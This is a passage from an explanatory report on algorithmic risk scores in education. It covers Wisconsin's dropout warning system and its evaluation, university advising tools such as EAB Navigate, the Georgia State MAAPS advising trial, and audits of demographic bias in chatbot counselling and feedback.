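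A red label is wrong equally often in both groups. But 44 percent of the Black graduates had a red label, compared with 8 percent of the white graduates, because the software put red labels on five times as many Black pupils. This 36-point gap is close to the one the department found. The scores are also more accurate for the Black pupils, since 60 is closer to the true 80 than 35 is.

If a counsellor has 100 tutoring places for all of these pupils and gives them to those with the lowest scores, every place goes to a white pupil. Yet the 500 Black pupils with red labels have the same chance of failing. In this example, Black pupils are more likely to be labelled and less likely to get the help that was supposed to justify the label.

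Nobody knows how often this happened in Wisconsin. Perdomo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the system widened the gaps, and schools did not record the data needed to find out. White and Black pupils often attend different schools there, so many never competed for the same counsellor's help. Most counsellors also used colour labels instead of exact scores, but the labels have the same problem near the cut-off, where a white pupil could be labelled red and a non-white pupil with the same real chance of graduating could be labelled yellow. Perdomo and colleagues compared white pupils with everyone else, including Asian pupils, so the difference for Black pupils alone could be larger or smaller. They recommend that institutions correct such errors when they build their models, and cite known methods for doing so.

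The correction would fix the queue but would not remove the false-alarm gap. In the table, if the software gave every pupil the right score, 80, and the department moved its cut-off to keep these pupils red, 44 percent of the Black graduates would still have had a red label. The only ways to close that gap are to use different cut-offs for different races, label fewer pupils, or improve the schools.

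### What pupils made of the label

The pupils Feathers interviewed hadn't known the system existed, so their scores couldn't have discouraged them directly, as the low predictions did in the borrower experiment. Any harm to them would have come through the adults who saw the scores.

The Markup quoted two Black seniors at Cudahy High School, near Milwaukee. Maurice Newton, who was working three jobs, taking advanced courses and running the Black Student Union, said that calling students "high risk" "doesn't motivate them to graduate". He thought the state should help people who need a home or other essentials instead of predicting their failure. Mia Townsend thought officials should use such predictions to improve schools like those she had attended on the north side of Milwaukee. Kennise Perry, who had a difficult childhood and thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, told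 The Markup that people succeed when someone gives them a second chance, but "you're already labeling them".

These accounts are good evidence of how the label feels to someone who learns about it, but weaker evidence that it did damage. It probably couldn't have done much in Cudahy, because the district's staff told The Markup that they had not known about the predictions and did not use them. Townsend's story also shows how a counsellor's judgment could make itself true without any software. After her grades became erratic, her counsellor declined to recommend her for advanced courses. Newton and her parents encouraged her to apply anyway, and she was enjoying two of them when she gave her account. Had she taken the counsellor's advice, her record would have shown no advanced courses.

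A more worrying case comes from the city of Racine, whose middle schools once used the scores to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme. The programme included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. This could lower a pupil's chances, which is the third premise of the argument that scores entrench inequality. Nobody has published results for the pupils who went through it.

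The department defended the labels as a way to get pupils help. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, said the data analysis was not racist and described it as "math that reflects our systems".

### Whether a red label changed the outcome

Red pupils graduated less often than green ones, but this doesn't show that the label had any effect, since the software gave it to pupils who were already struggling. Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared pupils just above and below the cut-off, who were alike except for the label.

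Pupils just below the line were labelled red and those just above it yellow. A few days' absence or a slightly different test score could have moved a pupil across the line, so near it the colour was close to random. If the red pupils there graduated more often, the extra graduations came from the label and whatever help followed it. Perdomo and colleagues used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, on 1,888 pupils within one point of the line, from districts that looked at the scores at least once a year. They checked that the pupils on either side had similar attendance, race and family income.

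Red labels raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points or so. That would be a large effect, about equal to the gap in graduation rates between schools at the state's 35th and 85th percentiles. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from minus 2 to plus 12 points. When the researchers widened the window to two points, which nearly doubled the number of pupils, the estimate fell to about 2 points. The same comparison between yellow and green pupils gave an estimate of 2 points, with an interval from minus 3 to plus 7.

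The Markup reported that the system "has had no effect" on the graduation rates of pupils labeled red, which is a stronger claim than the evaluation supports. The best estimate is an increase of 5 percentage points, but the data fit an effect of zero almost as well. García Mathewson (2023) described the result more accurately in a later Markup article, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, writing that the researchers couldn't rule out a 0 percent increase.

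Wisconsin's data do not show a self-fulfilling fall in graduation. Judging by the lower end of the interval, a red label might have cut the chances of pupils near the line by a point or two, but a large fall is very unlikely. If anything, the system was slightly self-defeating, as intended, with the label making these pupils a little more likely to graduate.

The method measures the effect only near the cutoff, and a pupil with a score of 30, whose file looks much worse, may have drawn a different reaction. The estimate is also much less certain for non-white pupils, the group critics were worried about. It was plus 2 points, with an interval from minus 7 to plus 11, which is consistent with either considerable harm or considerable benefit.

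The host of the PBS Wisconsin interview asked Feathers whether the false alarms might be pupils whom the warning had saved. The false-alarm rate alone cannot settle this, as the tutoring example showed, but the estimate helps. If the label added 5 points to the graduation rate, then about 65 of every 70 red pupils who graduated would have done so anyway. Even at the top of the interval, 58 would have, so most of the false alarms were mistakes.

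The system did learn from pupils it had already labelled, as the fifth premise requires, but slowly. Each year's model used the five most recent year groups whose results were known. The 2020–21 model learned from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and only the last three of those year groups had received scores. The labels also hardly changed graduation, so this feedback loop had little effect to magnify.

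### Trials of other warning systems

The label may have had little effect in Wisconsin because schools made little use of it. Two randomised trials elsewhere tested warning systems in schools that had agreed to use them. In *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) studied 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states, and randomly assigned about half of the schools to introduce a system. After one year, those schools had slightly fewer frequently absent pupils than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. The review *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the trial also found fewer course failures, which Perdomo and colleagues' summary leaves out. Mac Iver and colleagues (2019) reached similar conclusions in the second trial, which covered 41 schools over two years.

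These trials had better designs than Wisconsin's records allowed, because schools were randomly assigned to get the system. However, they measured outcomes in the first year or two, which is too early to measure graduation from a four-year school. Many schools in the larger trial also struggled to put the system into practice. On this evidence, warning systems do some good when schools use them, and there is no sign that identifying pupils as at risk lowered their attendance or grades.

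### Helping schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed a score for each pupil. They trained two models on about 160,000 past pupils. One used all the data, including each pupil's own test scores, attendance and race. The other used only facts about the school and district, such as class averages, spending per pupil and local incomes, so pupils in the same school got almost the same score. They tested both on another 40,000 pupils and looked at the 11 percent with the lowest scores, the share that the state labelled red.

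Of the pupils the full model picked, 61 percent graduated on time, against 68 percent of those picked using only school and district facts, so the full model is better at finding pupils who will not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters for deciding who gets help. If help adds 5 percentage points to a pupil's chance of graduating on time, anyone with a chance below 95 percent can benefit in full, and nearly everyone in both groups is well below that. Each group has about 4,400 pupils, so helping either one would produce about 220 more on-time graduates.

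The conclusion depends on help benefiting every pupil equally. If help instead prevents one in eight failures to graduate, the group chosen by the full model gains about 215 graduates and the group chosen by school about 176, because more pupils in the first group would otherwise fail. Perdomo and colleagues give a reason to expect the group chosen by school to gain more, because its pupils have better attendance and test scores, so they are nearer to graduating and may respond better to help. No one has tested which group would gain more. But Perdomo and colleagues are still right that a more accurate prediction is useful only if it changes how much good the help does.

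Choosing by school works well in Wisconsin because its districts are segregated. Pupils in the same school tend to have similar family incomes, test scores and chances of graduating, so a pupil's own details add little once the model has the school's. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10 percent of the pupils who don't graduate. Over two thirds of the pupils in those five are Black or Hispanic, and over 90 percent qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same holds somewhere as different as New York City.

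Helping whole schools instead of individual pupils also has advantages that don't depend on accuracy. A school can spend the money on smaller classes or better buildings, which can't be given to a single pupil. No child gets a red label for a new teacher to see. The state also avoids a legal problem because it no longer uses pupils' race. García Mathewson quotes Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, on the rule that a government may use race only in a way "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts is such an interest, but using race for that purpose is harder to justify if the system didn't prevent any.

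The proposal would miss some struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10 percent of the test pupils went unflagged when the model ignored their own records, although the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues expect counsellors to have more time to notice these pupils, because their schools have more resources and fewer pupils in trouble, but some would surely still be overlooked. The proposal closely resembles the department's 2011 request to send money to struggling districts.

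### The pause

In September 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told García Mathewson that it was studying its warning systems and considering changes. A few weeks later it wrote to school districts that it had decided to "pause" DEWS and a companion system that predicted readiness for college and careers. The department wrote that schools would lose access to the data on 12 October 2023 and that it wanted to explore tools that would better meet the needs of staff and pupils. The letter did not mention race, false alarms or the evaluation. The department advised districts to use their own local data to prevent dropouts in the meantime.

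By August 2026 the pause had lasted nearly three years, and the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction still displayed a notice that it "is evaluating the future of these early warning systems".

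## Risk scores and advising in universities

Some university software comes with advice about what a student should study, unlike Wisconsin's school dropout warning system. A student-success score estimates how likely a student is to finish a degree, or to finish it in their chosen subject, from data such as grades, test scores, finances and family background. About 1,400 American colleges and universities were using such predictions, according to Georgetown University's summary of a story by the education news site The Hechinger Report.

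Universities usually show the score to advisers, who help students choose courses and plan their degrees, and not to the students themselves. But from 2007, Purdue University in Indiana used a system called Course Signals to put a red, yellow or green light on each student's course page, and lecturers followed up with messages. Purdue reported that more students stayed on. Critics pointed out that some of the apparent benefit arose because students who stay longer take more courses, and so are more likely to have taken several with the lights (Dutta, 2026, *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education*).

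### Help, or a different major

An adviser who sees a low score can offer help, such as tutoring, a meeting or a small grant. The adviser can also suggest an easier course or major, which critics call steering. Navigate, made by the American company EAB, allows both. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reported that more than 500 institutions used it. Navigate rated each student as being at high, moderate or low risk of dropping out if they stayed in their chosen major. Its Major Explorer feature showed how that risk might fall if the student moved to another field.

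Suppose Denise, the invented calculus student, wants to be an engineer. Her adviser opens Major Explorer, sees that her chances look much better in business administration, and tells her so. She switches and graduates. In the university's records, the advice appears to have worked, but nobody will know whether she would have succeeded as an engineer.

Steering students away from a programme can also be good advice. Some competitive programmes choose their students late, after applicants have spent several semesters on required courses that may not count towards other programmes. Switching early saves that time, and students who drop out with heavy debts are often worse off than if they had never enrolled. But the pay gap in the United States between graduates with high-paying and low-paying degrees is nearly as large as the gap between college and high-school graduates, so a wrong suggestion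 could greatly reduce Denise's earnings even if she gets a degree.

### Race as a predictor

At four public universities whose data The Markup obtained (Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, Houston and Texas A&M), EAB's Navigate rated Black students as high risk at two to four times the rate of white students. At nearly all the institutions The Markup examined, the models used race as an input, in several cases as a "high impact predictor". According to Feathers, who wrote the original story, EAB built each model from that university's own past students, using between two and ten or more years of results. The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* says that criminal-justice risk tools have left race out since the 1960s.

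Few advisers had learned how the scores worked, and some administrators, including at Texas A&M, didn't know that race was an input. Texas A&M then removed the scores from advisers' screens and asked EAB for new models without race, while Houston made no changes. EAB said that its client universities disagreed about the value of demographic data, which suggests that the decision to include race was partly theirs. Georgia State University also uses EAB's platform but leaves race out of its alerts.

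Iris Palmer, who studies these systems at the think tank New America, doubted that removing race would solve the problem, because a model can infer race from a student's postcode, high school and family income. The research mostly supports her. Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, studied 33,133 students at the University of California, Irvine. Background and school results mattered most at enrolment, but college grades soon predicted dropout much better. A university that scores students after a few terms can therefore probably drop race with little loss of accuracy. But this would probably do little to narrow racial gaps in the predictions. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, cite an earlier study in which those gaps mostly persisted whether or not the model included students' race.

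A higher rate of warnings for Black students doesn't by itself show that the scores are wrong, since Black students in the United States graduate less often. Checking the scores requires comparing the predictions with students' actual outcomes.

### Whom the predictions get wrong

Gándara and colleagues used a national survey of 15,244 Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. Among those who went to a four-year college, they predicted who would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to leave high school. The predictions used 27 facts of the kind that universities use in their own models. The researchers trained four common types of model on 80 percent of the students, tested them on the other 20 percent, and repeated this with 30 different random splits.

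The models were right about 77 percent of the time, but a forecast that every student would get a degree would have been right roughly 70 percent of the time. The table converts the error rates and graduation rates that Gándara and colleagues report into numbers of students per 1,000 in each group. A false alarm is a student who graduated although the model predicted they would not, and a missed case is a student who did not graduate although the model predicted they would.

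| Per 1,000 students | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree | 718 | 728 | 559 | 633 |
| False alarms | 86 | 44 | 106 | 133 |
| False alarms as a share of those who earned a degree | 12% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Did not earn a degree | 282 | 272 | 441 | 367 |
| Missed cases | 183 | 199 | 146 | 103 |
| Missed cases as a share of those who did not | 65% | 73% | 33% | 28% |

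The models were too pessimistic about Black and Hispanic students who went on to succeed and too optimistic about white and Asian students who went on to fail. Gándara and colleagues call this bias against Black and Hispanic students. The results can also be read another way, as they could in Wisconsin. Nearly half of the roughly 185 white students predicted to fail earned a degree, compared with only about a quarter of the roughly 400 Black students predicted to fail. An adviser who took every warning seriously would be wrong about a larger share of the white students.

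Gándara and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the models. Overall accuracy barely fell, and one method improved it, but none closed the gaps.

The researchers first gave successful students from the disadvantaged groups more weight in training. This barely helped, so a shortage of these students in the data was probably not the main cause. In *College-Success Algorithms Often Get It Wrong for Students of Color* (Sparks, 2024), Anahideh gives another explanation. Admissions test scores predict college results well overall, but they are closely linked to race, and a low score predicts failure less accurately for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. Giving some students more weight doesn't make their test scores more informative.

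Another method altered the other data, such as native language and family composition, so that they revealed less about a student's race. It helped Black students in particular. But the correction software could only compare two groups, so Gándara and colleagues had to put white and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other. Balancing these two groups can leave differences between the smaller groups within them.

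The remaining two methods built fairness into the training and did better. *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025) reports that such methods cut false alarms among Hispanic graduates from 21 percent to about 2 percent. But the method that narrowed the gaps most still left some, and the other did not narrow the gap in the share of each group that the model predicted would succeed. Because the groups graduate at different rates, no correction to an imperfect model could have closed every gap at once.

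A correction can also do harm if the university uses the score to find students who need help. The easiest way to bring false alarms down to 2 percent is to predict success for nearly every Hispanic student. The model would then also predict success for many who are about to drop out, and advisers would miss them.

### What each error costs

| | The university offers help to students with low scores | The university steers students with low scores |
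|---|---|---|
| Score too low (false alarm) | The student gets help they could have done without, perhaps in place of someone who needed it | The student may give up a subject they would have passed |
| Score too high (missed case) | Nobody offers help to a student who needs it | Nobody suggests a change, and the student may pay for years of a degree they won't finish |

If a university used the model from the survey only to offer help, white and Asian students would have the most reason to complain. Of the students who were going to fail, it would overlook 65 percent of those who were white and 33 percent of those who were Black. Black and Hispanic students would get more help, some of it unnecessary. Gándara and Anahideh describe the unnecessary help as inefficient spending. That seems a minor problem if the help is a meeting, though a low score might also make lecturers expect less of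 a student.

If the university used the same model to steer students, Hispanic students would instead lose more than Asian students. The university would advise 21 percent of the Hispanic students who were going to earn a degree to consider something easier, compared with 6 percent of the Asian students who were. The same model could therefore help a group at one university and harm it at another, depending on how each uses it. The survey can't measure how much harm steering would do, because Gándara and colleagues predicted whether a student would earn any bachelor's degree, and steering depends on predictions about particular majors.

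### Georgia State's advisers

Georgia State University is the strongest example in favor of these systems, and its results show that they do not always entrench inequality. In 2012 it began checking more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against about 800 warning signs, such as a poor grade in a course that matters for the major. According to Dutta, an alert leads to contact with an adviser within about 48 hours. Georgia State says that its graduation rate has risen by 23 percentage points since 2003, and that Black, Latino, first-generation and low-income students now graduate at least as often as students overall.

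The software may not account for most of the 23-point gain, which is measured from nine years before the alerts began. The university also hired more advisers, going from one for every 700 students to one for every 300, and it now gives grants of up to $2,500 to students who would otherwise have to leave over an unpaid bill. A comparison over time cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the alerts.

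Georgia State therefore led a randomised trial called MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success) at 11 large public universities. The trial randomly divided 10,946 students who were poor or the first in their family to attend college (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, 2023). Half had their university's normal advising. The others also had a dedicated adviser, usually with no more than 150 students, who reviewed their degree plans and contacted them when an alert came in. The extra advising lasted three years at most of the universities and six at Georgia State.

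In 2019 the University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* reported positive results at five campuses, statistically significant at three. Little of these gains remained after six years. Across all 11 universities, 70 percent of each group had graduated. The table shows eight of the sites. Rossman and colleagues number most of these instead of naming them, but the student count at each site identifies it. "Still enrolled or graduated" means the student had a degree or was studying at least half time after six years.

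| University | Graduated, normal advising | Change in graduation with MAAPS (points) | Change in "still enrolled or graduated" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State | 61% | +7 | +4 |
| California, Riverside | 78% | −1 | −5 |
| Arizona State | 69% | −4 | −2 |
| Iowa State | 68% | −2 | −3 |
| Kansas | 62% | −2 | −1 |
| Michigan State | 72% | +1 | −1 |
| Oregon State | 68% | 0 | 0 |
| Ohio State | 59% | −2 | −1 |

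Purdue, Central Florida and Texas at Austin had no significant effects either. Each estimate could easily be six points too high or too low. Only two in the trial were statistically significant, a seven-point gain in graduation at Georgia State and a five-point loss at Riverside. Rossman and colleagues used a test that one result in ten would pass by luck, so with two outcomes at each of 11 universities, luck alone would produce about two significant results.

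The Georgia State result is still more believable than Riverside's. Georgia State designed the programme, ran it for twice as long and already had a central advising office. Its students were also ahead after four years, by 0.16 grade points and six credits. Elsewhere, most students also kept their old adviser, whom they often preferred. Some universities had no working alert system for the first half of the trial, and six lost staff, which increased the remaining advisers' caseloads.

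At Georgia State the gain went almost entirely to Black students. Their graduation rate was 55 percent with normal advising and 70 percent with MAAPS, compared with 68 and 69 percent for other students. The programme closed a 13-point gap while using race-blind alerts, which is the opposite of what the argument about entrenched inequality predicts. Advisers had about 10 percent more contact with Black students than with others, which Rossman and colleagues think may be part of the reason.

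The 15-point figure is probably too high. Rossman and colleagues also report the effect for all under-represented minority students at Georgia State, most of whom are Black, and it is only 6 points and not statistically significant. If both figures were right, the other 140 or so students in that category would have done about 20 points worse with the extra advising. A dedicated adviser is unlikely to have harmed them that much, so chance has probably distorted the results for these small groups.

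### The score without the extra advisers

In the Georgia State trial, students in both groups had advisers who received data and contacted them about problems, so the trial did not test the score. The MAAPS students differed mainly in having more planning and an adviser with half as many students. The 7 points therefore measure the effect of more of an adviser's time at a university that already has alerts. They do not show that the alerts help, or what the extra advisers would have achieved without them.

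Plak and colleagues (2022), in *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, tested the score more directly, in a randomised experiment at a large Dutch university. They gave student counsellors information about individual first-year students' risk of dropping out. The predictions were accurate, but using them in counselling neither reduced dropout nor improved students' results. Plak and colleagues suggest that counsellors may also need recommendations about what to do, much as schools in Wisconsin did.

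That result weakens both the case for risk scores and the case against them. It suggests that a score does little good without something useful to offer the student. It also gives no sign that telling counsellors which students are likely to fail makes those students fail more often. An average can hide harm to a smaller group, but a strong self-fulfilling effect among students generally would have increased dropouts.

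The records of Georgia State's advisers give a better idea of what the extra staff contributed. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,507 meetings with 424 students in the MAAPS group. Advisers had recorded which of 20 actions they took, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling. The paper compared students who looked alike in the university's data when they enrolled, and tested whether the advisers' actions still helped predict how those students later did. If so, the advisers might have been using information that software couldn't get from the same data. Five kinds of action did help predict how students later did, and they made up two thirds of all the actions recorded in those meetings.

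This is an upper estimate of how much the advisers' own knowledge mattered, because some of the students who got timetable advice had asked for it, and students who asked about next semester's courses were probably coming back anyway. But the notes are convincing evidence of the kind of thing advisers learned. One student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Another was moving between the homes of friends and relatives. Schechtman and colleagues couldn't obtain the risk scores, so they couldn't check how often advisers followed or ignored them.

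### Looking for students who were steered

The Markup wrote that universities were "steering Black kids away from the sciences". Its evidence was the design of Major Explorer, the gap in risk ratings, and experts' opinion that the two together would probably have this effect. That is a good reason to worry, but The Markup did not count how many students changed major after an adviser looked at their score.

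Rossman and colleagues compared students' majors at Georgia State and found that, in spring 2020, 16 percent of Black students in the trial were majoring in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the same as for other students. The figure was also the same among the students with MAAPS advisers alone. So any steering there did not leave Black students less likely than others to major in these subjects. Georgia State says that the number of its students graduating in them has doubled since it began using predictions.

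This check is limited. It counts majors at one moment, so it doesn't show who switched or what Black students wanted to study when they arrived. It also groups all the sciences together, so it would miss a move from engineering to a less demanding science. The Hechinger Report found that minority students at Georgia State were over-represented in some less lucrative fields, which might reflect steering, their own preferences or the schools they came from. Steering is also less likely at a university that leaves race out of its alerts and has spent years on closing gaps than at some others.

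In one of the advisers' notes that Schechtman and colleagues studied, a student hoping to study nursing said they were having trouble with mathematics, and the adviser wrote, "Without being discouraging, I explained the GPA requirements." (GPA is the average of a student's grades.) The student might well have heard this as advice to give up, but it might also have been very useful to them. In another note, an adviser pressed a student who wanted a break from mathematics to take the course anyway. Of the 318 reasons for acting that the researchers counted in the notes, 27 concerned the choice of major, and some of those students may have already wanted to change.

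If steering does occur, it would closely fit the last two steps of the argument. Navigate scores a student's chances in a chosen major, and EAB trains the scores on what earlier students at the same university did. If the data count a student who leaves engineering as having failed to finish it, then each student an adviser talks out of engineering lowers the scores of similar students who come later. Georgetown University quotes Palmer as worrying that a student on the edge of success may take such advice as a reason to give up. Nobody has published the data that would show whether this happens, but any university using the software could compare students whose advisers opened Major Explorer with similar students whose advisers didn't.

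Software makers are likely to build more of these comparisons. Dutta proposes a continually updated computer model of each student, which could simulate how they would do in different majors. Dutta also warns that a model that quietly moved minority students out of engineering would be "algorithmic tracking with a friendlier interface". Dutta's safeguard is that the software should add to a student's options and leave the decision to the student. That may not be enough, since Denise also made her own decision when she left engineering. The experiments on expectations suggest that a discouraging forecast is most likely to matter when a person makes a single choice that they will rarely revisit, and choosing a major is that kind of choice.

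## Chatbots as school counsellors and career advisers

Students can now get an opinion on their chances from a chatbot, without a university's software or an adviser like Denise's. For *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026), EAB, the company that makes Navigate, surveyed more than 5,000 American teenagers. It found that 46 percent were using tools such as ChatGPT to look for colleges in autumn 2025, up from 26 percent that spring.

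A chatbot's advice usually leaves less of a record than a risk score does. The university kept Denise's score of 35 percent, so an analyst could at least compare it with the result. No school or employer keeps a record of what a chatbot tells a teenager about medical school. If the teenager then never applies, nobody can find out whether the advice was a false alarm.

In psychology, an affordance is what a thing lets a particular person do. Stairs afford climbing to most adults, but not to someone in a wheelchair. In *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, Fazelpour and Magnani (2025) use the term "aspirational affordance" for the way a society's shared stories, images and ideas help a person imagine some futures but not others. They call it an aspirational harm when AI distorts or narrows these shared resources and so makes it harder for people to imagine options they really have. A teenager who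 never thinks of medicine hasn't lost a place to someone else and may not have been insulted, so neither harms of allocation nor harms of representation quite describe what happened.

Fazelpour and Magnani expect chatbots to have more influence than films or advertisements, because a chatbot adapts to the person and talks to them in private, where nobody else can object. They don't claim that an answer always has the same effect, since a teenager with a doctor in the family may ignore it. Their argument is philosophical, and its strength depends on whether chatbots give different groups different advice and whether people act on it. Researchers know much more about the advice chatbots give than about what people do with it.

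### One student, fifteen descriptions

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) ran a matched-profile audit, which tests a system on cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership. They wrote 900 short descriptions of American school pupils, covering ten situations that school counsellors handle, such as choosing a college, placing a pupil in an advanced course or responding to absences. Each description came in 15 versions. One said only "a student", and the other 14 named an identity: eight combinations of race and gender, four levels of family wealth from low-income to affluent, and two immigrant or first-generation backgrounds.

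Adamczyk and colleagues told six models to act as a counsellor with 15 years' experience and asked three questions about each version, which produced 243,000 answers. The models had to reply with a single letter, which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 4. On one college question, 1 meant going straight to work and 4 meant a good university. They defined a group's bias as its average score minus the average for "a student".

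The descriptions also varied in detail. The thinnest contained the identity and the fact that someone was assessing the pupil, and nothing else. These are some of the results for that version:

| Pupil described as | Situation | Difference from "a student" |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | Graduation planning | −0.59 |
| Affluent | Graduation planning | +0.39 |
| Low-income | College counselling | −0.42 |
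| Affluent | College counselling | +0.47 |
| Black and female | College counselling | +0.37 |
| Asian and female | College counselling | +0.36 |
| From an immigrant family | Selection for gifted programmes | −0.34 |

A difference of −0.59 would result if the words "low-income" moved the answer down by one option in 59 of every 100 cases. In graduation planning, the gap between low-income and affluent pupils is 0.98, or nearly one option, such as from a professional career to the next option down. Working-class pupils fared about as badly as low-income ones.

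The results for race followed a different pattern. Black female pupils scored above the control in college counselling, although Adamczyk and colleagues cite research in which teachers underestimate Black pupils. They suspect that the companies overcorrected when training the models. When pupils were described in vaguely negative terms, as inconsistent and sometimes disengaged, nearly every group scored higher than an unlabelled pupil with the same description, as though the label excused the behaviour. Black male pupils described this way scored 0.56 above the control for gifted programmes. Hispanic male pupils, however, scored below the control for gifted programmes and extracurricular activities.

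For six of the situations, Adamczyk and colleagues could combine the three questions into one score, which gave 756 comparisons between a group and the control. Of these, 111 (14.7 percent) were statistically significant after a correction that should keep false positives to about one in twenty of the significant results. Most comparisons showed no reliable difference, but the class gap stood out because it recurred across situations.

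The bias also varied a lot between models, so how much of it a student meets depends partly on which app they use. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest class gap. GPT-5.2 had hardly any bias, and of the 14 groups only working-class pupils scored significantly differently from the control. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek Chat were close to the average of the six. Gemini Flash 3.5 didn't put any group below the control on average, and DeepSeek Reasoner favoured every racial group, including white pupils. These models were recent when the audit appeared in April 2026, but OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones.

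### Filling the gap from the group

The average bias, ignoring its direction, fell from 0.19 with vague descriptions to 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. Bias from the wealth labels fell most, from an average of 0.31 with the thinnest description to 0.08 with middling grades. Adamczyk and colleagues conclude that a model with little information about a pupil relies on what it associates with the pupil's group.

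The bias also shrank for pupils with ordinary grades, where the answers had room to move either way. When a pupil has a 3.8 average, every version may get the top answer, so no gap can appear, but this can't be the whole explanation for the smaller bias. The exception was DeepSeek Reasoner, whose scores for the labelled groups were still 0.29 above the control, on average, when the pupils had ordinary grades.

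Giving the models facts about a pupil sometimes reversed a bias instead of shrinking it. On several questions about whether a pupil's problems came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances, models given vague praise of a pupil blamed a lack of effort more for working-class pupils than for the control. When the models were given average grades, their answers were more sympathetic to working-class pupils than to the control.

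The least detailed prompt is an odd question, because the model knows only that the pupil is poor. Poor pupils in the United States are less likely to end up at good universities, so a lower score may be fair as a forecast. It is much worse as advice, because a student who asks a chatbot about college usually wants to know what is open to them, and the average outcome of people with similar parents is a weak guide to that. A good human counsellor would ask about grades before answering. The models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't ask anything, so the audit may overstate what would happen in a real conversation.

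### Advising poor students and admitting them

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic request. In its prompts, 360 invented students of different nationalities, genders and economic classes asked chatbots for three universities where they would have a good chance of getting onto a master's programme. The chatbots tended to suggest less prestigious universities to poorer students. They suggested social science and development studies more often to women, engineering and computer science more often to men, and gender studies and social work disproportionately to transgender students. Depending on the model, between 52 and 80 percent of the suggestions were in the United States or Britain, whatever the student's own country.

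The question was about the chance of acceptance, though a cheaper university may be sensible advice for someone short of money. The basic version of the prompt gave no grades, so the models again had little to go on except the group. They were small versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral from 2023 and 2024, which a free app might use but which are far behind the current ones.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, found the opposite bias when models acted as admissions officers. They invented 30,000 applicants, using statistics from the Common App, the form that many American colleges share, and asked four small models from 2024 (Qwen 2, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) to admit or reject them at 60 institutions. Llama rejected nearly everyone. The other three favoured applicants who qualified for a fee waiver, a sign of low income, giving them between 1.86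 and 5.87 times the odds of admission of otherwise similar applicants. Academic performance still mattered more than anything else about the applicant.

Less direct signs of wealth had the opposite effect: applicants from richer postcodes and private schools had a small advantage. So a model might favour an applicant who says they are poor and mark down one whose address only suggests it.

The two kinds of audit may have reached different results because the researchers asked different questions. Adamczyk and colleagues mostly asked for a forecast, and being poor lowers a forecast. Nghiem and colleagues asked who deserved a place, and American admissions guidelines encourage officers to make allowances for hardship. They also gave their models every applicant's grades, test scores and activities. This explanation is only a guess, since nobody has put both questions to the same models. If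 it is right, a chatbot could discourage a poor student from applying to a college whose own software would have favoured them.

### Softer feedback

Bias can also take the form of kindness. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders and asked for comments to help the writer revise, then asked again with one extra fact about the writer. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or earlier.

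The models commented differently on the same essay depending on how the prompt described the writer. For a white writer, they tended to discuss evidence and the structure of the argument. For a Black writer, they offered more praise, often for the power of the writer's personal story. Hispanic pupils and those labelled as English language learners got more corrections of their English. Girls got comments about how the model loved their confidence. Black, Hispanic, Asian and female pupils, and those labelled as unmotivated or learning-disabled, got more praise and less constructive criticism than the pupils they were compared with. Pupils labelled as low achievers instead got short, blunt comments about spelling.

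Praise isn't obviously bad for pupils. In North Carolina, pupils with optimistic teachers did slightly better. But these teachers presumably still told children what was wrong with their work, and a pupil told only that an essay is powerful doesn't learn what to fix. Tan and colleagues compared the wording of the comments but didn't test whether they affected anyone's writing.

Teachers also seldom type a pupil's race into a chatbot, as The Hechinger Report notes in its account of the study. When Tan and colleagues used only names associated with a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The worry is greater for software built into a school's systems, which may already hold a pupil's language status and past results.

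### What to ask for at work

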